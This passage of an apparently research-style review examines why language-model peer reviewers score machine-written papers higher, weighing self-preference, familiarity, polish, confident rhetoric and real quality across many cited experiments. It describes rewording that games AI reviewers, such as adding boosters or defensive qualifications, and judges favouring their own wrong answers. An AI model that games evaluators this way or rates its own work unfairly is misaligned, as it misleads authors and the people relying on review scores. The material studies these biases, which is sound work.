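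Chae and colleagues ran a larger test in the second part of their study. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one by the judge itself and one by another model, and labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when labeled as the judge's own. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's.

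The true source made no difference, but the study's design largely guaranteed that result. The study paired selections using the scores the judges had given them without labels, so any preference the judges had for their own work had already affected the pairing.

In a follow-up closer to peer review, the ten models wrote 90 research proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 reworded them in a uniform style, and the judges scored them from 1 to 10 on a review form. When a proposal was labeled as the judge's own, its overall score rose by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but its feasibility score fell by 0.12.

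Popov put the supposed author in the filename, for example Document_from_Claude. He wrote the four texts himself and collected 10,944 scores. Labeling a text with the judge's own model family instead of a rival's changed its score by an average of between −0.10 and +0.05 points, but the effect varied widely between texts. The Claude judge scored one text 0.56 points lower under its own family's name than under rivals' names, and another 0.75 points higher.

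For the 90 machine-written texts, naming the correct model family raised the Gemini judge's scores by 0.16 points and the other two judges' scores by only about 0.02. All three judges scored texts with a person's name 0.11 to 0.13 points higher than texts with a model's name.

These effects are smaller than the one Chae and colleagues found, perhaps because their label explicitly identified the judge as the author. A judge that sees "Claude" in a filename has to connect the name with itself, and it may also respond to the named model's reputation.

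Labels probably don't explain the results on papers, because neither ICLR's reviewers nor the models in experiments normally see authors' names. If a paper were known to be machine-written, its score would probably fall, since eight of the ten judges in Chae and colleagues' study marked down work that they believed came from another language model.

### From short answers to whole papers

Familiarity can explain a general preference for machine-written papers only if reviewers find them more familiar than human-written ones, whichever model wrote them. Most of the evidence on familiarity, including the studies by Wataoka and colleagues, Awuni and colleagues, and Pombal and colleagues, compares one model's output with another's. These three studies do not show how predictable human writing is to the same judges.

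There is some reason to expect human writing to be less predictable, because perplexity-based detectors can work only if machine-written text is usually more predictable than human text, even to a model that did not write it. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person, and human summaries were also the easiest to tell apart from their own. However, the study had no human ratings, so it does not show whether people would also have found the human summaries worse.

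If machine-written phrasing is familiar to all models but most familiar to those in the same family as the writer, each reviewer should give its own family's papers the largest bonus. The evidence is mixed. GPT reviewers raised their scores more than Claude did for papers that GPT models had rewritten, which fits. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, Gemini favored the DeepSeek-drafted papers more strongly than DeepSeek-R1 did. Any extra bonus DeepSeek-R1 gave its own work was too small to distinguish from other differences between reviewers.

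Results from short text may also not apply to full papers. Awuni and colleagues calculated predictability from the first 400 characters of each answer, only a few sentences. Papers contain equations, numbers, names and tables, whose predictability may depend little on who wrote the surrounding text. Technical terms also become easier to predict as they recur. The perplexity gap between human and machine papers could therefore be smaller than the gap between short answers. But a reviewer might base much of its opinion on the abstract and introduction, where wording matters more.

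Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a judge chose between two outputs than when it scored each one separately. Reviewers normally score one paper at a time, so self-preference would probably affect a review less than head-to-head tests suggest.

Popov's results show that the bias can still be considerable when judges score single texts. Two of his judges gave their own model families bonuses of 0.34 and 0.55 points, which exceed the 0.28-point gap between machine-drafted and human papers in the simulated conference. But his judges scored only writing quality. A review form also covers evidence, originality and importance, so a preference for the wording should affect the final rating less, unless it also affects how reviewers judge those criteria.

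### Measuring familiarity in full manuscripts

The missing experiment would compare a reviewer's ratings of human and machine papers that are equally predictable to it and that human experts consider equally good. Researchers would need a reviewer with open weights, so that they could calculate the probability it assigns to every token and measure its perplexity on whole papers.

If familiarity causes the bonus, it should disappear in these matched pairs. If the reviewer is recognizing its own work, the bonus should remain only for papers written by the same model. A bonus that remained for all machine-written papers would need another explanation. The perplexity studies described above all measured answers to questions or prompts, so we can't use them to choose between these explanations for papers.

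A published paper may have been in the reviewer's training data, which would make it predictable for reasons unrelated to its style. Using only manuscripts written after the reviewer was trained would avoid this. Matching papers on predictability could also produce an unrepresentative sample, because the most predictable human papers and the least predictable machine papers may be atypical of their groups.

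Awuni and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by changing how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. For papers, researchers could prepare two versions of one human-written manuscript that make the same claims with equal clarity, one with phrasing more predictable to reviewer A and the other with phrasing more predictable to reviewer B. If familiarity matters, each reviewer should give a higher rating to the version that is more predictable to it. A real difference in quality would tend to lead both reviewers to favor the same version.

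## Polish and uniform style as the cause

Language-model reviewers might reward smooth, uniform and conventionally organized prose no matter who wrote it. Machine-drafted papers would then score higher because language models write this way by default, and a good copy editor could give a human paper the same advantage.

### How polish differs from familiarity

Polish is a property of the text alone, so all reviewers that favor polished writing should prefer the same version of a paper. Their preferences could differ if they favor familiar writing instead, because a passage that one model predicts easily may be hard for another to predict.

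If polish and uniform style are the cause, a human-written paper polished to the same standard should get the same advantage as a machine-written one, even if a person did the polishing. A machine-written paper should also lose its advantage if someone makes the prose rougher without changing the claims. If familiarity were the cause instead, human editing would help only where it made the text more predictable to the reviewer.

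In Li and colleagues' simulated conference, human-written papers scored higher after a model had polished them. This fits the first prediction, but familiarity could also explain it. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to find which features of style go with high scores and then change those features one at a time.

### The style of the machine-drafted papers

Li and colleagues measured stylistic features of their 100 human-written and 100 machine-drafted papers, leaving out the appendices, and correlated each one with the papers' scores.

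| Feature | Human | Machine-drafted | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper length (words) | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Words per sentence | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Distinct word pairs, as a share of all pairs | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade level | 11.5 | 13.3 | 0.19 |
| Distance between grammatically linked words | 4.2 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
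| Subordinate clause ratio | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

The machine-drafted papers are shorter than the human papers, with a more varied vocabulary and fewer subordinate clauses. Their sentences are also shorter, but their Flesch–Kincaid grade is higher. Because the grade rises with sentence length and syllables per word, the difference must come from longer words. The formula implies about 2.1 syllables per word, against 1.9 in the human papers.

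In every row, the more machine-like value goes with a higher score. But the correlations are weak, and they pool human and machine-drafted papers. Because the machine-drafted papers scored higher, whatever the reason, any feature more common in them will correlate with the score even if no reviewer responds to it. With the spread of scores estimated earlier, a gap of 0.28 points implies a correlation of about 0.37 between authorship and score. A feature that correlates at 0.75 with authorship but doesn't influence reviewers would then correlate at 0.28 with the score, the same as the share of distinct words. Correlations within the human papers alone would be more informative.

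The vocabulary gap also partly reflects length. Writers repeat common words, so the share of distinct words falls as a text grows. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) finds that this share falls as a power of the text's length. The machine-drafted papers were 17% shorter, so they would have had a higher share of distinct words even with the same habits of word choice.

Length, however, accounts for at most about 30% of the gap. Cutting the average human paper to the length of the average machine-drafted one, without losing any distinct words, would raise its share of distinct words from 0.26 to only 0.31. Some of the remaining gap may come from content, since a paper that describes real experiments in detail has to repeat the names of its methods and datasets.

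In a much larger study, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,277 journal articles submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research. In many fields, ChatGPT's quality scores were more strongly associated with long, complex abstracts than the experts' scores were. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results on complexity but not on length, since shorter papers scored higher in the simulation.

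Kousha and Thelwall did not test whether complex language causes higher scores. They also had expert scores only for departments, not for individual articles, which would weaken any association between those scores and an article's style.

### Papers about risks and limitations

Li and colleagues also counted negative terms in the abstracts, using a list of 51 words and phrases. Human-written papers scored lower the more of these terms they contained, while machine-drafted papers scored higher. The machine-drafted abstracts stayed positive in sentiment no matter how many negative terms they contained, so Li and colleagues conclude that the reviewers penalize negative framing.

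The list cannot separate tone from topic because it mixes topics such as "stereotypes" and "attacks", judgments such as "inadequate" and "falls short", and ordinary technical words such as "gap" and "sparsity". Topic alone is an unlikely explanation, because the machine-drafted papers came from the same keywords as the human ones but showed the opposite trend.

Another possibility is that the reviewers prefer papers that solve a problem to papers that document one. The model that drafted the machine-written abstracts was prompted to explain why the problem was hard and how the paper solved it, so negative terms in those abstracts would often describe a difficulty that the paper claims to overcome. Many human-written papers on bias or risk offer no new method. In a sample review that Li and colleagues reproduce, the simulated reviewers give an average score of 5.14 to a paper on the fairness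 of language models' predictions from tables of data. All three complain that it confirms known biases or proposes no new remedy, and none objects to its tone.

The sentiment results for human papers are also puzzling. Li and colleagues write that sentiment polarity rose with the number of negative terms. If a higher value means a more positive tone, as it seems to for the machine-drafted papers, the lower-scoring human papers were more positive, which contradicts the framing explanation. A better test would reword the same abstracts in a more positive or negative tone without changing the topic or findings.

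### Vocabulary and confidence

Macharla Vasu and colleagues made four versions of each ICLR 2026 paper, changing two aspects of style separately. One version imitated habits that linguists associate with native writers of English, and another imitated those of non-native writers. The native version had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences and academic phrases. The non-native version was plainer but still grammatical and fit to publish. Of the other two versions, one sounded confident, with more boosters (words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates"), and one sounded hesitant, with many more hedges.

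Six models reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of the 504 papers for which each version scored higher. The versions tied on the rest.

| Reviewer | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Hesitant higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
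| Gemma 3 | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

No reviewer had a statistically significant preference between the native and non-native versions, and the two versions' average ratings differed by at most about 0.1 points. All six reviewers significantly preferred the confident version to the hesitant one. Claude's preference was the strongest, at 7.0 to 1 before rounding. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant version.

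The reviewers might have ignored the native style because the two versions were too alike. To check this, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to place substantial weight on linguistic style and presentation. On a subset of 126 papers, GPT-5.5 then favored the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, Claude 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. These three models can therefore detect the difference, but the test doesn't measure how they behave with ordinary instructions. Qwen and GLM showed no significant preference even when told to weigh style.

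Under ordinary instructions, four of the six reviewers, including Qwen and GLM, gave the native version a higher clarity score slightly more often. The better prose evidently raised their clarity scores but not their overall ratings, which counts against the idea that polish in general raises ratings.

All six reviewers scored the confident versions higher on soundness, significance and evidence. Some of this may have been justified, because the rewording could change what was claimed. In one of the study's examples, the original says that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content", while the confident version says that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a claim that the requirement has been met.

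### Comparison with the untouched papers

The same six models also reviewed the original papers, which provides the comparison that a test of favoritism needs.

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
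| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

These averages mostly show a penalty for hesitation, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that reviewers systematically reward confident rhetoric. Every reviewer rated the hesitant versions significantly below the originals, by half a point on average. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. Claude and Gemini rated them significantly below the originals.

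The unequal size of the changes probably explains much of this. The hesitant versions had about 12 more hedges per 1,000 words than the originals, while the confident ones had only 1.3 more boosters and 0.7 fewer hedges. The originals were already fairly confident, so the rewriter had little uncertainty to remove.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also edited hedges and boosters separately and had GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini score the results. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores. Removing the added boosters lowered only Claude's scores. Adding boosters to the hesitant versions lowered all three reviewers' scores, although a preference for confidence should have raised them. A program made these edits with word lists and simple rules, so it may have produced awkward sentences that contained both a hedge and a booster. This awkwardness could also explain part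 of the drop in scores from added hedges.

The native versions are the closest in the study to polished human papers, and they did not beat the originals either. Their average scores ranged from about 0.6 points below the originals with Gemini to about 0.1 above with Gemma. Gemini also rated the confident versions more than half a point below the originals, so its lower scores may reflect some flaw that rewriting introduced. Without Gemini, the average difference between the native versions and the originals is close to zero.

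This result conflicts with the first prediction. Claude Opus 5 changed 43% of the sentences in the native versions, close to the 40% polishing that raised scores by 0.25 points in Li and colleagues' simulation. The scores did not rise here, possibly because many ICLR 2026 authors had already used a language model, which would leave less to polish.

No one has tested the second prediction by making machine-drafted papers rougher. The plain, non-native versions come closest. They also contain a good deal of machine-written text, and ordinary reviewers rated them as highly as the native ones. But humans wrote most of their text, and the prose was plain without being clumsy. A proper test would make a fully machine-drafted paper less fluent and disrupt its paragraph structure while keeping its claims, then check whether its lead over human papers shrinks.

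### Qualifications that models add

Language models can also change how strongly a paper states its claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They call a change defensive when it narrows or questions the authors' claim without support in the material the model received. A typical addition is a statement that the results do not by themselves establish some conclusion.

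The instructions largely determined how often models added unsupported qualifications. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, all 12 models stayed near the level of the authors' originals. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onward added many more, and GPT-6 Astra added the most. In paragraphs that analyzed results, it wrote 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all paragraph types, it softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no qualifications. The strongest single-prompt trigger was a request to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and even Claude Opus 5.5 added some qualifications in response.

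Two machine reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scored the paragraphs from 1 to 10. Paragraphs that a model had revised to address a reviewer's concerns scored higher than ones the same model had only polished. The average difference was 1.29 points for GPT-5.5, 1.22 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5.5.

To test whether the qualifying words caused the gain, Liao and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.7, delete only those words. Across 144 paragraphs, the overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Some of that drop may be due to the loss of text, since it ranged from 0.41 points when Grok cut less than 15% of the words to 1.24 when it cut more than 23%.

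A reviewer could reasonably reward some of this caution. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers and found most of its retractions warranted. They also checked 60 qualifications added by three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The machine reviewers saw only one paragraph, without the supporting evidence or matching caveats that appeared elsewhere in the paper. The scores might rise less if the reviewers had the whole paper.

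Four other PhD students read 20 of GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs in the polished or the defensive version, without knowing where the texts came from. On a seven-point scale, they rated the defensive versions 0.70 points lower for ease of reading and 1.05 points higher for effort. The machine reviewers, however, had scored the defensive versions higher for clarity. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but their ratings suggest that machine reviewers can reward something other than what people consider polish.

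These results seem to conflict with the penalty for hesitation that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found, but the two studies changed different things. Scattered uses of "may" and "appears" may make a paper's evidence look weak, while an explicit statement of what an experiment does not show may look rigorous. Text length could also explain the difference, since one study used whole papers and the other single paragraphs. If the first explanation is right, the reviewers respond more to specific rhetorical habits than to general polish or confidence. That would also count against Li and colleagues' explanation of why papers about risks score low, because statements about what the results fail to show are negative in tone but raised the scores.

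Liao and colleagues found that scores for two machine-written versions of the same paragraph can differ by a point or more, several times the 0.28-point gap in the simulated conference. A reviewer may therefore seem to favor or disfavor machine-written papers depending on what their authors asked the model to do. The experiment does not show whether reviewers prefer machine-written paragraphs to human ones, because Liao and colleagues did not score the authors' originals.

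### Who gains and who loses

If general polish raises scores, authors who write in a second language would gain the most from using a language model, because editing would change their prose the most. Machine-drafted papers would lose their advantage once nearly all human authors polished their papers too. If familiarity raises scores instead, authors would also have to guess which model will review their paper and edit with a similar one.

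The evidence so far suggests that second-language authors who write clean, plain English lose little with machine reviewers and may even do better than with human ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small experiment in which human reviewers gave the same abstracts lower ratings when they were written in non-native-like English. But the non-native versions in their own study contained no grammatical errors, so the study does not show how machine reviewers treat papers with many mistakes.

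Heavy hedging seems to be a greater risk for second-language authors than a limited vocabulary. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the two aspects of style together on 126 papers. All six reviewers favored the confident, non-native version over the hesitant, native one more often than the reverse, and the difference was significant for four of them. They also cite research finding that native and second-language writers express certainty differently. An author who uses words like "may" out of habit or training could lose points for hedging, even with excellent English. Authors who ask a model to anticipate a reviewer's objections may gain points, but human readers may then find the paper harder to follow.

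The conference's instructions could also put non-native writing at a disadvantage, even though ordinary reviewers do not. When instructed to weigh style heavily, GPT-5.5 would have accepted 14.3% of papers only in the native version and 0.8% only in the non-native version.

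## Real differences in quality as the cause

A language-model reviewer may score machine-written papers higher because they are better. A language model can make a manuscript clearer, and a careful human reviewer would also give the clearer version a higher score.

### What a clearer paper deserves

Conferences treat clarity as part of a paper's quality. Reviewers using the forms in *MMReview* (2025) assess whether a submission is clearly written and adequately informs the reader. They score soundness and presentation separately from 1 to 4, and give an overall score from 1 to 10. A clearer paper can therefore deserve a higher overall score even if the research is the same.

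Human reviewers also reward machine rewording. Inside Higher Ed's *AI-authored abstracts "more authentic" than human-written ones* (2024) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo in which 17 experienced peer reviewers rated abstracts on computer game design. On a five-point scale for honesty, human-written abstracts averaged 3.38, and human-written abstracts that a model had paraphrased averaged 3.82. Abstracts written entirely by a model averaged 3.32, so the gain came from rewording human text, not from machine authorship. A paraphrase can't make an author more honest, so the reviewers apparently let the wording influence their ratings of honesty.

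A paper's quality depends on its presentation, meaning how well it explains the work, and on its research, meaning whether the question matters, the methods are sound and the evidence supports the claims. A model that rewrites a paper can improve the presentation, but it can't improve the research without doing new work. A model that drafts a whole paper could in principle do better or worse than a human on either.

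### Which scores rise after rewriting

Several experiments found a different pattern from the one expected if reviewers reward only clearer presentation. In that case, rewriting a paper should raise its presentation score, raise its overall score a little, and leave its soundness and contribution scores unchanged.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared rewrites of the same paper. For each of 20 combinations of rewriter, reviewer and prompt, it measured how closely changes in the overall score followed changes in the more specific scores.

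| Specific score | Correlation with the change in overall score |
|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.21 to 0.69 |
| Contribution | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| Presentation | 0.02 to 0.24 |

When a rewrite raised the overall score, it usually also raised the reviewer's scores for the research, while presentation scores changed much less consistently. Some of this link is probably noise, because a model that scores generously on one run may raise several scores together. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) likewise reports that rephrased abstracts raised soundness and contribution scores more than presentation scores. The confident versions in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment also scored higher on soundness, significance and evidence.

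Some of these gains may be deserved because the rewrite made the paper clearer. A reviewer may miss a control experiment in a badly organized paper but find it in a better organized version, which would justify a higher soundness score. The written reviews could confirm this if the reviewer called the control missing in the first and mentioned it in the second. This explanation is less convincing when the rewrite only replaces "suggests" with "demonstrates".

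If rewriting made some papers much clearer than others, different reviewers should also agree on which papers had improved, but they barely did. For papers rewritten by GPT-5.5 and scored under one of the review prompts, the changes in overall score from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had a correlation of 0.16. The correlations for the other two pairs of reviewers were 0.11 and 0.03. Noisy scores would lower these correlations, and so would an equal improvement in every paper. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that reviewers were responding to improvements any competent reader could see.

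### Subtracting quality from preference

To find out how much of a preference is undeserved, researchers need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* proposes one for judges that choose between their own answer and another model's:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which a gold judgment prefers that answer

A gold judgment is the best available estimate of which answer is really better. Suppose a judge picks its own answers in 69 of 100 pairs, and its answers are better in 60 of them according to the gold judgment. The judge's rate is 19 points above an even split, but 10 of those points reflect better answers, so only the other 9 count as bias.

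The underlying model is a logistic curve. If *δ* is the real difference in quality and *b* is the judge's bias, then

P(judge prefers its own answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*δ* + *b*))

With *δ* at 0.4, this gives the 69% in the example when *b* is also 0.4, and the 60% when *b* is zero. The measure shrinks when one answer is far better. If *δ* is 3, the same bias raises the judge's share only from 95.3% to 96.8%, because few pairs are left for it to change.

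In the experiments, the gold judgment was the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The correction sometimes removed an apparent bias completely. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs, but the gold judgment preferred them in 54.5%, so any bias was slightly against Qwen's own answers.

Small models had much higher bias scores. When the basic versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B judged each other's answers, the 8B model's bias score was 21.6 points and the 70B model's was 0.4. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B.

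These scores may reflect poor judgment more than self-preference. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If the gold judgment almost never preferred that answer, the judge's bias score would be close to 50 points, even though it had no preference. Score compression creates the same kind of false bonus in paper reviews. Correcting for quality therefore works well only if the judge can recognize quality.

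### When a judge's own answer really is better

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so it didn't need a gold judge. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The analysis of bias used only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

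Strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for Llama's 70B model. On the other two kinds of question, both models' figures were between 81% and 89%.

But when Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Both findings can hold because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own is correct in 95. If the judge chooses its own answer in 93 of those 95 pairs and in 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its choices in its own favor are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

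The judge may have repeated its original misunderstanding, as in Pombal and colleagues' coding tests, rather than favored its own text. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict chose their own wrong answers less often, which suggests at least part of the problem was careless judging.

A reviewer's preference for machine-polished papers can be mostly justified on average and still fail where it matters most, such as when the reviewer gives a high score to a polished paper with a serious error.

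### Papers have no answer key

Nobody has a list of correct scores for research papers. The importance of a question and the originality of an idea are matters of judgment. Soundness is easier to check, but a manuscript omits some of what a checker would need, such as raw data and unreported experiments. Citations arrive years later and depend partly on fame and fashion.

Researchers can establish correct answers for particular parts of the task by planting errors in manuscripts, rerunning code or looking up references. Chen and colleagues argue that even subjective tasks usually contain such checkable parts. These checks can show that a reviewer overlooked a false claim, but they don't provide an overall score.

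A vote among several language models, like the one in *Beyond the Surface*, would not solve the problem either. The vote can help test whether one model favors its own writing, because there is no reason to expect the other models to share that preference. But if all the models favor machine-written prose over human prose, the vote has the same bias, and subtracting it removes the bias that researchers want to measure. Even for short answers, the vote matched human verdicts on only 74 of 100 pairs.

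### Human judgment as the substitute

That leaves human experts, who often disagree with one another. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that 49.5% of the papers accepted by one committee in 2014 were rejected by the other, as were 50.6% in 2021. These figures are a little lower than the 57% that Zhu and colleagues cite, but they still show a great deal of disagreement. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected 75% of the first one's choices. The real rate was only about a third lower.

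Human judgment can still serve as a standard when reviewers disagree at random, because random disagreement averages out over many readers. But to estimate within 5 percentage points how often people prefer machine-written papers, a study would need nearly 400 independent judgments, and Li and colleagues had 30. A bias that most human reviewers share, such as a dislike of prose that sounds machine-written, would remain however many readers took part.

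Kim and colleagues reduced the disagreement by asking narrower questions. They recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Over 469 hours, the scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and machine reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The last column in the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked each paper's best and worst human reviewer.

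| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Experts can therefore judge machine-written scientific text to be better than good human work. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer in the last column was statistically significant, but Claude's and Gemini's leads were not. All three models were wrong more often than the best human. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, and a reader who valued accuracy most would have ranked the reviewers differently.

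The scientists still disagreed on some of the narrow questions. Two of them independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but nearly all criticisms were rated correct, so random ratings with the same share of "correct" would have agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed on which of three levels of significance to assign 59.9% of the time. The scientists could also probably recognize the machine reviews by their distinctive format, a claim followed by quotations.

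The study gives another reason not to use a panel of models as the standard. Two machine reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in about 21% of comparisons, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of models provides less independent evidence than the same number of people.

### A parallel from reviews of papers

No study has asked a large panel of experts and a language model to judge the same human- and machine-written papers. The closest parallel, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), compares reviews instead of papers. It used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 judged which review in each pair was better. Three former journal editors judged ten of the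 pairs without knowing that a machine had written one review in each.

GPT-5.5 preferred the machine review in every pair. The editors preferred it in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. Subtracting the editors' rate from GPT-5.5's, as in *Beyond the Surface*, gives an excess preference of 13 percentage points. But quite different situations could produce nearly the same numbers.

| Machine review really better | Editors recognize the better review | Editors choose the machine review | GPT-5.5 chooses it | Excess preference |
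|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 100% of pairs | 87% of the time | 87% | 100% | 0 points |
| In 90% of pairs | 95% of the time | 86% | 100% | 10 points |
| In 75% of pairs | Always | 75% | 100% | 25 points |

In the first row, the machine judge has no bias, and the editors' mistakes account for the whole difference. In the last row, the judge wrongly prefers the machine review in a quarter of pairs. Even that row is compatible with the data, since an expected rate of 75% would produce 26 or more choices out of 30 about one time in ten.

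The sample is too small to choose between them. If the 30 judgments were independent, the editors' true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. But all three editors read the same ten pairs, so the judgments were not fully independent. If the editors always agreed, the range would be roughly 55% to 97%. We also can't infer the strength of GPT-5.5's preference from its perfect record, because even a slight preference can produce 100%.

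King and Worthington tested for a preference for machine style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the machine reviews kept their advantage after the human reviews were rewritten in the same style, and also among reviews of similar length. Phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. A weaker preference could still have gone unnoticed if the machine reviews won nearly every pair both before and after the rewrite.

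Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges saw the reviews without the manuscripts, so they may have judged form instead of substance. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) partly answers this objection. When GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript, it still preferred the machine review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. But this repeats the test with the judge whose preference is in doubt, so giving the manuscripts to more editors would be a stronger check.

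The machine reviews were probably better in most pairs. The editors' choices support this, as do ratings by the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, who judged reviews from earlier models against the papers themselves. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 also favored the machine reviews more than their quality justified.

### How much quality can explain

Better presentation plausibly explains part of the preference for rewritten papers. In Laurito and colleagues' abstract test, models chose GPT-4's version 78% of the time, and people chose it 61% of the time. If people's choices are the gold standard, about 40% of the models' preference would be justified (11 of the 28 points above an even split), though only six people judged the abstracts.

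Quality is a weaker explanation for the scores of machine-drafted papers. In Li and colleagues' simulated conference, these papers scored well even though their results were invented, so better research cannot be the reason. Results that only looked strong do not easily explain the scores either, because the human annotators saw the same results and leaned toward the human-written papers.

A human and a machine can differ widely on presentation alone, as a case from July 2026 shows. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, a professor describes editing a paper by Claude Fable 5 line by line because he found it hard to read. He thought his version was a substantial improvement, but Fable and the other models he asked all preferred the original. He was judging his own editing, so he may have been wrong. But if other experienced readers agreed with him, the models' preference would have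 little to do with how clear readers find the paper.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed conference records in which human reviewers rated machine-assisted papers lower on average, which is also evidence against the quality explanation. But if those reviewers marked papers down partly for machine-sounding prose, using their ratings to correct for quality would overstate the language models' bias.

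## AI reviewers screening papers by AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system is a pipeline of language-model agents that turns an idea into a finished paper with little or no human work. Several of these systems contain their own reviewer, so a language model judges a machine-written paper before any person reads it. If that reviewer favored machine-written text, the harm would depend on how the system uses the review score.

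### What the reviewer does inside the system

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described an early system that proposed ideas, edited and ran code, wrote the paper section by section, and had GPT-4o review it under NeurIPS guidelines. Each paper cost about $10 to $15, and each review 25 to 50 cents.

In this design, the review could guide changes to the paper, and its score could go into an archive that the model consults before proposing the next idea. In the reported runs, however, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for reviews, which was faster, so the scores did not influence later ideas. They did use the scores to support the claim that the system can write papers that its own reviewer rates above a top conference's acceptance threshold. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 38 papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data. The papers averaged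 3.82, and the best scored a 6, or "weak accept".

The current version, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), relies on automated judgment much earlier in the process. GPT-4o decides which experiments to extend, based on their results and the quality of their plots. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next stage. The finished paper then gets five reviews from OpenAI's o4-mini and a final decision from a simulated area chair. Yamada and colleagues used the review scores to compare versions of the system, and concluded that papers improve with newer models and with more computation per paper.

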